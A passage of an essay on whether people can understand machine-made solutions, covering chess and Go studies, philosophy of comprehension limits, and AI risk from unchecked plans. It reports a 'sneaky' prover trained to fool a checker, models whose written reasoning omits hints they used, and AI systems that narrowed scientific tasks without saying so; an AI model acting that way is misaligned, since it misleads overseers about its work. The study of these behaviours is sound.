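| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but solved two of the four new ones.

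Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about valuing space above material (a player's pieces and pawns), but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept because a rook move seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn. By AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which Schut and colleagues put down to overthinking.

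Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average might vary by chance) of 0.12. But with changes this uneven, the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least about 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but it is less certain than the published figure implies.

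The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange moves, a player might start looking for strange moves in general, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. When they taught the network, they addressed the same problem by training it on random positions for comparison. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have been a similar check.

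Although the study tested only four grandmasters, it makes it likely that the best players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas from a short lesson. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already removed the concepts that seemed hardest to teach. They also warn that their descriptions of the remaining concepts may miss some of the depth, so the grandmasters may have learned to use ideas that nobody can yet put into words.

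### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and within a few years anyone could download a superhuman program. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to compare each player's chances of winning after the actual move with the chances after the program's own choice. The comparison used 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

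Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

However, players may have copied moves without understanding them. Someone who memorises an opening from a program will play moves that a similar program rates highly, whether or not they know what the moves are for. The increase in new moves doesn't rule this out, because a move copied from a program still counts as new the first time a professional plays it.

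Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim's earlier analysis of 1.3 million moves by professional Go players provides some evidence against the objection. Players improved once they could see a program's reasoning, such as the continuations it expected, but not when they could see only its moves. If they had simply been copying, seeing AlphaGo's earlier games should have helped them too. However, the programs that displayed their reasoning also let players look up any position, which made copying easier.

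Copying also works better in the opening than later in the game. The same openings recur often, but most games soon reach positions that neither player has studied, where a memorised move is little use. Improvement in those later positions is therefore better evidence of understanding than improvement in the opening.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

Go players have to work out for themselves why a program prefers a move. A language model can write its reasons down, but training it to answer correctly doesn't teach it to write clearly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems.

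When researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate but harder to follow. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one long answer, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably with solutions the model wrote before the training, but they were slower and made more mistakes with those it wrote afterward.

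The researchers then tried to train for readability as well. They taught a much smaller model to predict whether a solution was correct, and had the large model play two roles, one helpful and one sneaky. The large model earned rewards in both roles for solutions that the small model rated highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. Each round started with a fresh small model, trained partly on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones. This made it harder for the large model to succeed with solutions that only looked convincing.

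The method worked when the small model had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation to train as the large one. When it had taken only a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable, perhaps because such a weak model can't check the solutions at all. When the two models were the same size, the one writing the solutions solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily predict and exploit the mistakes of a checker much like itself.

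The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the ones the model wrote before this training, and many more were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

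School mathematics is a favourable case because the contractors could probably have solved most of the problems. The researchers also had the correct answers to train with, which nobody has for an open problem. A 45-second check tests whether a reader can verify a solution, but doesn't measure whether the reader has learned anything from it.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate solution for people to read. Many commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, now do something similar. The main drawback is the extra computation, though the written solution may also not reflect how the model reached its answer.

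### Readable explanations that fail to teach or mislead

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) applies Michie's test to explanations written by language models. The task was to choose the best first test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A good test divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven.

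A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, which language models then translated into ordinary English. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, graded the English versions higher than the hand-written templates that people had learned from successfully in earlier experiments, including the Island Game.

The researchers analysed the results of 144 people. Forty had practised alone, 62 had read the models' explanations and 42 had read short explanations by experts. All then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these.

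The experts' explanations did seem to help people who had started well. Among the 56 people with the best scores on their first question, those who had read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. The models' explanations gave these high scorers no advantage over practising alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating. But it fits the Island Game results, because the experts kept to the central rule, while the models wrote more.

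The model graders' ratings had not predicted what would help people learn. For one task, several explanations they rated highly made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was connected, which the researchers found by checking the explanations by hand. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. Current ones may well explain things better, but finding out would require testing people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that AI systems for research should aim to improve scientists' understanding and later work, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

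An explanation can also be right about the subject but wrong about how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of its network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer gave the school method of carrying the one. That explanation is more useful to a pupil than an account of what the model did, because a person can follow it, but it would mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

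In another experiment that year, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent. Michie's test would not detect such omissions, because it measures whether people get better at a task, not whether the explanation describes what the machine did.

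## Could people understand any solution in principle?

Experiments can test what people learn from an explanation in an hour, but not what they could learn with unlimited time and better tools. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that with such time and tools people could understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a machine may reach a solution long before people do, but people could eventually understand it.

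### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch's argument, which he made in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), has five steps:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can in principle run any program that another thinker could run.
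2. The hardware of two universal computers can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can make up a difference of that kind with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
4. What remains is software, meaning knowledge and ways of thinking, and people can acquire that by learning.
5. So if something has an explanation, people can come to understand it.

In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to defend this view. The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with it. He thinks aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied that any special hardware for such insights would have to be a computer. A part of the brain affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could do the same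 job in somebody who lacked that part.

He also thinks that calling a concept out of reach is a bad explanation, because one could say that about anything. To illustrate, he suggested that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting prepared lines. A claim that a limit exists needs an argument for why, such as logicians' proofs that some mathematical questions are undecidable. Deutsch thinks understanding can continue even then. If the laws of physics contained a function that no program could compute, physicists could call it f(x) and study its properties without being able to work out its values.

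However, even very simple systems can be universal. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine whose rules fit in a table of 24 entries. A chimpanzee that learned to use the table, and had enough paper, would also be universal in the sense of the first step. Whatever sets people apart must therefore be part of the fourth step, and the theory of computation does not guarantee that people can learn every explanation.

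Patel challenged that step by citing a national literacy survey in which, by his account, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level and could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with serious brain defects. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to go through learning it, and to relatives of his who quickly learned new languages when they were forced to emigrate.

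Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch answered that some unidentified factor might lead adults to treat such twins alike. That is possible, but he offered no evidence. Patel's literacy figure is weak evidence too, because the survey tested English and about a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants.

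Neither man's evidence shows whether slower learners would eventually stop making progress or just take longer. If a specialist needs five years to learn a subject, someone who learns at a tenth of the speed needs fifty. That person can understand the subject in principle, but in practice almost nobody would finish.

### Finite minds and extra memory

Unlike Turing's universal machine, brains and real computers have limited memory, so some programs will always be too large for them. People also can't erase their minds and load a different program, so an inherited habit of thought might limit them permanently without their noticing.

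Deutsch addressed the first problem in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He said his laptop also has finite memory but behaves exactly like a universal machine until someone reaches that limit. People who reach a limit can often add memory. Turing had modelled his machine on a person with a finite number of states of mind who works on paper.

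For example, someone checking that the round, square and curly brackets in a long formula match must remember which brackets are still open, and in what order. She might manage four in her head, but she can keep track of four hundred on paper by adding each opening bracket to the end of a list and crossing it off when she reaches the bracket that closes it.

Paper works well here because she only ever needs the last item on the list. It helps her much less to see how distant facts fit together, so the reply to the objection about finite minds is convincing for calculation but less so for insight.

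### Running a program without understanding it

People can also carry out a program without knowing what it does. Suppose someone is told to write two numbers side by side, then keep halving the left one, ignoring remainders, until it reaches 1, and double the right one each time. She must then cross out every row in which the left number is even and add up the remaining numbers on the right. If she starts with 13 and 24, the next rows are 6 and 48, 3 and 96, and 1 and 192. She crosses out the row with the 6 and gets 24 + 96 + 192 = 312.

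She has followed the program perfectly, but she may not have noticed that it multiplies 13 by 24. Even if someone tells her, she may not know why it works. It works because 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, and the rows she kept contain 1, 4 and 8 times 24. Once she sees this, she can adapt the method to a problem the instructions don't cover, which she might never have thought to do from running the program alone. To work out 3^13, she squares where she used to double and multiplies where she used to add: 3 × 81 × 6,561 = 1,594,323.

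Deutsch distinguishes running a program from having knowledge. He told Pinker that a universal machine mainly lacks the knowledge needed to write its programs. But this distinction leaves a gap in his argument, because the first step shows at most that people could run the program of a more capable mind, while the fifth requires that they could also understand that mind's reasons.

One could say that the person and the tool together understand the solution. The philosopher John Searle made this idea famous in 1980 by arguing against it. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Some critics replied that the man, the rulebook and his notes together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese.

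Philosophers still disagree about Searle's example. But even if the whole system understands, the man doesn't, and he can't use the system's understanding to explain anything to a friend. Deutsch's conclusion is about people, so it matters whether they understand a solution themselves or are only part of a system that does.

The example also leaves out the time required. A person doing one multiplication and one addition every ten seconds would need about 128,000 years to work out a single token of Llama 3.1 405B's output by hand. Walker reports Pinker's general point that a universal machine can do everything only with an arbitrary amount of time and computing power. Deutsch had already accepted in the earlier interview that people couldn't solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. A computer could do the arithmetic much faster, but then the person would no longer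 be carrying out even the individual steps.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

A comparison with chimpanzees supports Deutsch's conclusion without relying on Turing machines. People have built aircraft, rockets and telephone networks, which chimpanzees would never build however long they had. Nobody has named a comparable feat that a machine could achieve but human civilisation could not, even if it had until the end of the universe. A machine with more memory, more speed and many parallel trains of thought might only solve the same problems sooner. If so, people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and there is no further threshold for machines to cross.

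The fact that nobody can name a solution people couldn't understand is weak evidence that none exists, because a mind that lacked a concept would struggle to describe the problems that require it. A chimpanzee, for example, can't list the theorems it doesn't know. People can use language to state many problems they can't solve, and they can store descriptions that are too long to remember. But they can state a problem only if they already have the concepts it involves or can build them.

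The comparison also depends on what help people are allowed. If they can use any computer, including an AI more capable than themselves, everything the AI solves counts as something people can solve, and the claim becomes true by definition. A more useful question is what human civilisation could do if it never built such an AI.

People were the first species on Earth to accumulate knowledge on this scale, so they are probably close to the minimum ability it requires. That minimum could also be the maximum, which might seem an odd coincidence but has a precedent in computation. Rogozhin's 24-entry machine can compute anything a supercomputer can. Nobody has shown that the ability to explain things works the same way. People differ widely in how well they understand and invent explanations, which suggests that this ability comes in degrees, although they might differ only in speed.

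The claim that people could understand any solution in principle is also less impressive if they have until the end of the universe to do it. A problem that takes a machine a week and civilisation ten thousand years is as far out of reach for everyone now alive as building a rocket is for a chimpanzee.

### The case for permanent limits

Some philosophers think that certain truths are permanently out of reach. Opponents call this view the new mysterianism, but the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, thinks "truism" is a better name. The genes that give people arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects the mind to have similar limits. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much they train, because they lack the concept. Chomsky has long distinguished problems, which people can hope to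 solve, from mysteries, which they can't, though a mystery for one species may be solvable for another.

Chomsky's argument makes it likely that human minds have some limits, but it doesn't show that any particular truth is beyond them. He also notes that people can't navigate the way ants and bees do, but can sometimes match them with instruments. An inborn limit therefore doesn't always stop people from getting the same result by other means.

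Research on language, Chomsky's own field, provides another example. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* credits the linguist Andrea Moro with experiments showing that some languages are impossible for the brain. In a 2003 study by Moro and colleagues, German speakers managed to learn both real rules from Italian and Japanese and invented rules that no human language uses, such as placing the word for "not" by counting words. But as they improved, activity in a brain area important for language increased only for the real rules, so they had apparently learned the invented ones as puzzles.

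The philosopher Colin McGinn went further and named questions that he thinks people can't answer, including how the brain produces consciousness and whether the will is free. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough to understand it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) points out that the obstacle has to lie in the mind itself. People can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other creature in the same place, so this isn't cognitive closure.

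McGinn thinks people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. This works for sentences, which consist of words, and for objects, which consist of particles. Consciousness doesn't seem to be built from parts of the brain in this way. McGinn concludes that its explanation, although natural, requires a kind of thinking that people don't have.

### Reasoning about what nobody can picture

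Vlerick (2014) replies in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that a limit on how people represent the world need not limit which parts of it they can represent. One creature might locate a point on a map by two coordinates, and another by dividing the map into squares, then repeatedly dividing the square that contains the point. Even if neither could use the other's method, both could locate the point as precisely as they liked. Similarly, an alien theory that people could never learn might describe something they can describe in their own way.

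Vlerick also accuses McGinn of judging people's abilities without counting their tools. McGinn had compared the limits of thought to people's inability to fly, which aeroplanes have overcome. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute, which would have made relativity unthinkable. Mathematics helped Einstein conceive of them differently, so tools can change how people reason as well as how much they can calculate.

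Vlerick and Boudry add that most of McGinn's evidence concerns bewilderment, such as his remark that "the head spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about consciousness. Such bewilderment may show that people can't grasp the answer intuitively, but it doesn't show that they can't find it and reason about it.

*The end of science*, a later paper by Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), illustrates the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Anybody can work out how many corners, edges and square faces a tesseract has, though perhaps nobody can picture one. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Sliding it in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, produces a tesseract. The cube's starting and final positions provide 16 corners and 24 edges, and each of the 8 moving corners traces one more edge, which makes 32 edges. Each of the 12 moving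 edges traces a square, which makes 24 squares when added to the 6 faces of the cube in each position. Someone who understands this can repeat the step for five dimensions and find 32 corners and 80 edges.

That person has reconstructed the reasoning and used it on a new case, so the tesseract is intelligible in the relevant sense, whether or not anyone can picture it. Similarly, physicists can't picture a particle in two places at once, but they use quantum mechanics to predict the results of experiments extremely accurately.

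These examples show that people can use a theory that doesn't feel natural, but not that they can find or use every true theory. Vlerick accepts that some aspects of the world may be beyond human reach. Boudry and colleagues want anyone who believes a mystery is permanent to show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody can show this, or show that a suitable tool will always turn up, because nobody knows what tools people will invent.

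People can also have an accurate representation of something without understanding it. For example, the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is accurate, and people can store it, copy it and have a machine check it without understanding it. Vlerick and Boudry require more than accuracy. They define the kind of understanding that matters to science as a coherent network of representations that fits the facts, but such a network could still be too large for one person to follow.

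### Yampolskiy's claim that some AI decisions are incomprehensible

Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI will make decisions that people can't understand. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions can have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no person could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions.

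Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a loan. A full explanation would list every fact and every weight in the network, and nobody would learn much from it. A short one might mention only the two most important facts, but Yampolskiy regards that as inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. However, an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose the bank tests the network and finds that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's debts had been £2,000 lower and everything else the same. That explanation is short, exactly true and useful to the applicant. Yampolskiy's requirement of completeness would rule out most explanations that people give each other.

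He argues from the fact that some strings of digits have no shorter description, but this doesn't show that an AI's useful decisions also lack one. He also uses Gödel's theorem that some true statements can't be proved within a given system. If a decision were equivalent to such a statement, the AI couldn't prove it in that system either, so the theorem doesn't distinguish people from machines.

Yampolskiy argues that because some possible minds have more states than a human brain, a person could never fully understand them. But understanding something doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A child can understand how an eight-digit mileage counter works, even though it has a hundred million states.

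Yampolskiy's comparison with children is more persuasive. Parents who explain to a five-year-old where babies come from leave out DNA, and he expects a superintelligence to have to simplify even more for adults. He suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above about 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has scored that high. The number means very little, because IQ compares people with each other and doesn't measure the difficulty of ideas. On the usual scale, fewer than one person in 10^23 would score above 250. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his proposal to rate an algorithm by the least intelligence anyone needs to design or understand it, which avoids this problem. Applying it would still require a measure of intelligence that works beyond the human range.

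Yampolskiy accepts that people and superintelligent machines might belong to the same theoretical class if people had infinite time. But a machine that could hold a trillion items in short-term memory would seem unlimited to people. His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what people can do in practice, which doesn't contradict Deutsch.

### Epistemic opacity

In work from 2004 and 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its result. Such opacity can be temporary, but a process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all of this.

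A program that simulates a cluster of a thousand stars might apply Newton's law of gravity to all 499,500 pairs of stars at every step. An astronomer understands the law and can check any single calculation. But a million steps involve about 500 billion calculations, which would take her nearly 16,000 years to check at one a second. She understands every concept involved but can't follow the whole process.

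Scientists can still find out whether to trust such a program by running it on cases where they know the answer, or by using smaller steps and seeing whether the result changes. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls such computations "externalized deductions" and sees them as a way for science to escape the limits of human short-term memory.

A process can also be too hard to follow step by step and still have a short explanation at another level. A star may have left the cluster because it passed close to a pair of stars and their gravity flung it out. Deutsch made a similar point to Pinker about the Battle of Waterloo. Even if Napoleon lost because an atom had moved left instead of right years earlier, a historian would explain the defeat by strategy, guns and troop numbers.

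How opaque a solution is can change over time, and it depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. The proof would become less opaque as specialists explained parts of it. Lean's check would be enough to assure a mathematician that the hypothesis is true, but to know why, she would need to understand the ideas in the proof.

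Humphreys's view is the most useful of these for judging machine-made solutions, because it applies to a particular person at a particular time. It is consistent with both Deutsch's claim that there is no concept people cannot understand and Yampolskiy's claim that there are some decisions nobody will ever follow from beginning to end.

### One person, a community and an enhanced person

Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson. Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community understands it collectively, which they call "distributed comprehension", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, looking for the limits of science in a single brain is a mistake.

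A group can know more than any of its members, but its knowledge may not fit together as well as it seems to. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the proof fills more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

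A group also has more trouble applying an idea to a new case when the case involves parts that different people understand. A hundred specialists form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If the new case depends on a connection among three parts, somebody has to bring the right three people together, and at least one of them has to learn enough about the other parts to see the connection. A good summary can make this much easier. Without one, the group may understand every part of an explanation between them and still be unable to answer a simple question about the whole.

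Deutsch's third step relies on enhancement, which could mean anything from using a laptop to having more working memory. A person can get results from a laptop without understanding how it computed them. If extra memory worked as smoothly as her own, she might hold forty chunks in mind at once and easily see a solution that nobody else can. She would understand it, but might not be able to explain it to anyone without the same enhancement. An engineer would have the same trouble explaining a transistor to her five-year-old self, even though that child grew up to understand it. No existing device extends a person's working memory nearly this far.

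### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes are about what "understand" means. Newton's theory of gravity is an example. Chomsky recounts that Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. Later physicists grew used to the idea, and in Chomsky's view they had lowered their goal from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible. Vlerick and Boudry would see the same history as a success, because a theory can be accurate and usable even if it offends common sense.

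Both sides agree that the theory predicts the motion of the planets, that students can learn to apply it and that it doesn't explain gravity by contact between bodies. They would expect the same results from testing physicists on it, so this part of their disagreement is verbal. Whether a community understands the Higgs boson, or Searle's room understands Chinese, is also partly a verbal question, because people can agree on what each person in the group or the room can do and still describe it differently.

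Other disagreements are about facts. Very long teaching experiments could help show whether slow learners eventually catch up or stop at some level. Researchers could build extra memory to find out whether it becomes part of a person's own thinking. As people study more machine-made solutions, they will also learn how often these have explanations short enough for one person to follow.

The largest factual question is whether there is any true theory that people could never use or understand, whatever tools they had. Chomsky expects that there is, while Deutsch disagrees. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his view wrong, and a long failure to solve a problem wouldn't prove Chomsky right. Boudry and colleagues think that if science does have a limit, people will probably experience it as a gradual slowdown, with each advance taking more effort than the last. But the slowdown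 would look much the same whether people were approaching a permanent limit or lacked a tool that somebody would invent later.

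## What slow understanding means for the risk from advanced AI

A hospital board or a finance ministry that receives a plan from a machine usually has to decide on it within weeks or months. If people would need ten years to understand the plan, it hardly matters to the board that they could do so in principle. Many worries about advanced AI depend on this difference in timing. They can be put as an argument:

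1. Machines find effective plans faster than people can come to understand them.
2. People who receive such a plan must accept it, refuse it or delay until they understand it.
3. Under competition, refusing and delaying are both costly.
4. So people will accept some plans that they don't understand.
5. Some effective plans do serious harm, and people can't reliably pick these out without understanding them.
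6. So people will probably accept a harmful plan sooner or later.

Even if the machine isn't hostile, a small risk of serious harm adds up when people keep accepting plans they don't understand. Suppose, using invented rates, that one plan in a thousand would do serious harm and that an organisation accepts ten plans a week without understanding them. The chance that it accepts at least one harmful plan is about 41 per cent in the first year and 93 per cent over five years.

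### How fast machines find good plans

In mathematics, machines can already produce proofs too long for a person to read, such as the 200-terabyte proof that solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in 2016. Mathematicians can use software such as Lean to check formal proofs, but most plans have no such checker.

Machines have done much worse at open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

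The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Agents are improving quickly at shorter tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents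 completed 13 per cent of these on their own in March 2026 and 35 per cent in October.

The argument's opening claim is therefore true of mathematics but still a forecast for most other fields. But even a bad plan can take a long time to judge. The researchers who graded the agents' papers found them dense and could hardly tell what mattered in them, and this kind of grading takes an expert days.

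### Fields without a checker

Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, as Hindustan Times points out. Even within one field, some results are much easier to check than others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack only speeds up an earlier method and is still far too slow to run, so someone has to check the reasoning.

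A medical trial can show that a drug helps patients even if nobody knows why. The argument leaves out that people can partly check a plan they don't understand by trying it on a small scale and watching what happens.

Trials are worst at detecting rare and delayed harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, doctors can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in a thousand. To rule out a harm that affects one in a million, they would need three million patients. Strategy and policy are even harder to test. A government can try a new benefit in one town, but it can't run repeated trials of a strategy for deterring war, and its opponents will change their behaviour once they see what it is doing.

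A developer's own tests can also mislead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did best when a doctor suspected an infection. Such mistakes are harder to catch in a model that people can't easily interpret.

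Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks people couldn't judge a powerful AI's plans at all before carrying them out. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that such an AI would consider options that people don't, and that its plans would rely on how the world works, which people only partly understand. For example, someone in the thirteenth century who saw the correct design of an air conditioner still wouldn't know why cold air came out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet. Yudkowsky concludes that people could fully understand an AI's plans in advance only if it were much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

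Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called this overconfident in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his experience, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every area of research and development. Recent cases, such as Claude's answer about the elliptic-curve seeds, support his view when there is a good way to test the answer.

The air conditioner example supports both men's views. Anyone who built one could tell from the cold air that it worked, but not whether it was safe. Around 1930, engineers began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because these gases weren't poisonous or flammable. The engineers understood their machines thoroughly, but it took until 1974 for two chemists to work out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. So people can approve a harmful plan even when they know exactly how it works.

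### A correct answer to the wrong question

Even a perfect checker can only confirm that a plan meets the goal somebody wrote down. Suppose three patients arrive at a clinic with one doctor. Treating a sprained wrist takes 10 minutes, a cut 20 and a heart attack 60. The manager asks a machine for the order with the shortest average wait. The correct answer is to treat the heart attack last, after a 30-minute wait, and that plan would pass the check because the manager's goal didn't include urgency.

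The machine puts the wrist first, then the cut, then the heart attack. The patients wait 0, 10 and 30 minutes, an average of about 13. If the doctor started with the heart attack, then the wrist and the cut, the waits would be 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of about 43. A program can check all six possible orders and correctly certify that the machine's order gives the shortest average wait, but the patient with the heart attack may die.

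Anybody would notice the mistake with three patients. In a plan for forty hospitals, the same mistake might affect a few patients in each, and the manager might read only the certificate. The remedy is to check the question as carefully as the answer. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can state in a line and have agreed on for generations. It is harder for a hospital plan, because there is no agreed definition of a well-run hospital.

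A machine may also change the question without telling anyone. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and produced 135 papers. None met all the requirements set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and in 21 cases the AI had narrowed the task without saying so.

Better instructions might not be enough for a much more capable machine. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to obey people and argues that people would struggle to give it sensible instructions. An ant that could give people orders might ask for sugar, but it couldn't ask them to leave the drainage of its field alone, because it doesn't know what drainage is.

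### What delay cost in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September.

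The attackers had combined cheap AI models with tools such as ARTEX, which developers wrote so that organisations could test their own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that they got in through default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. These methods were not new, but according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers could now work more quickly and persistently at low cost. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds the NCSC's warning that attackers can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

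These attacks show that delay can suddenly become more dangerous. An organisation that had put off changing a default password for ten years without consequences could now lose its systems within days. The attacks are not evidence that machines have found plans people can't understand, because security experts understood them.

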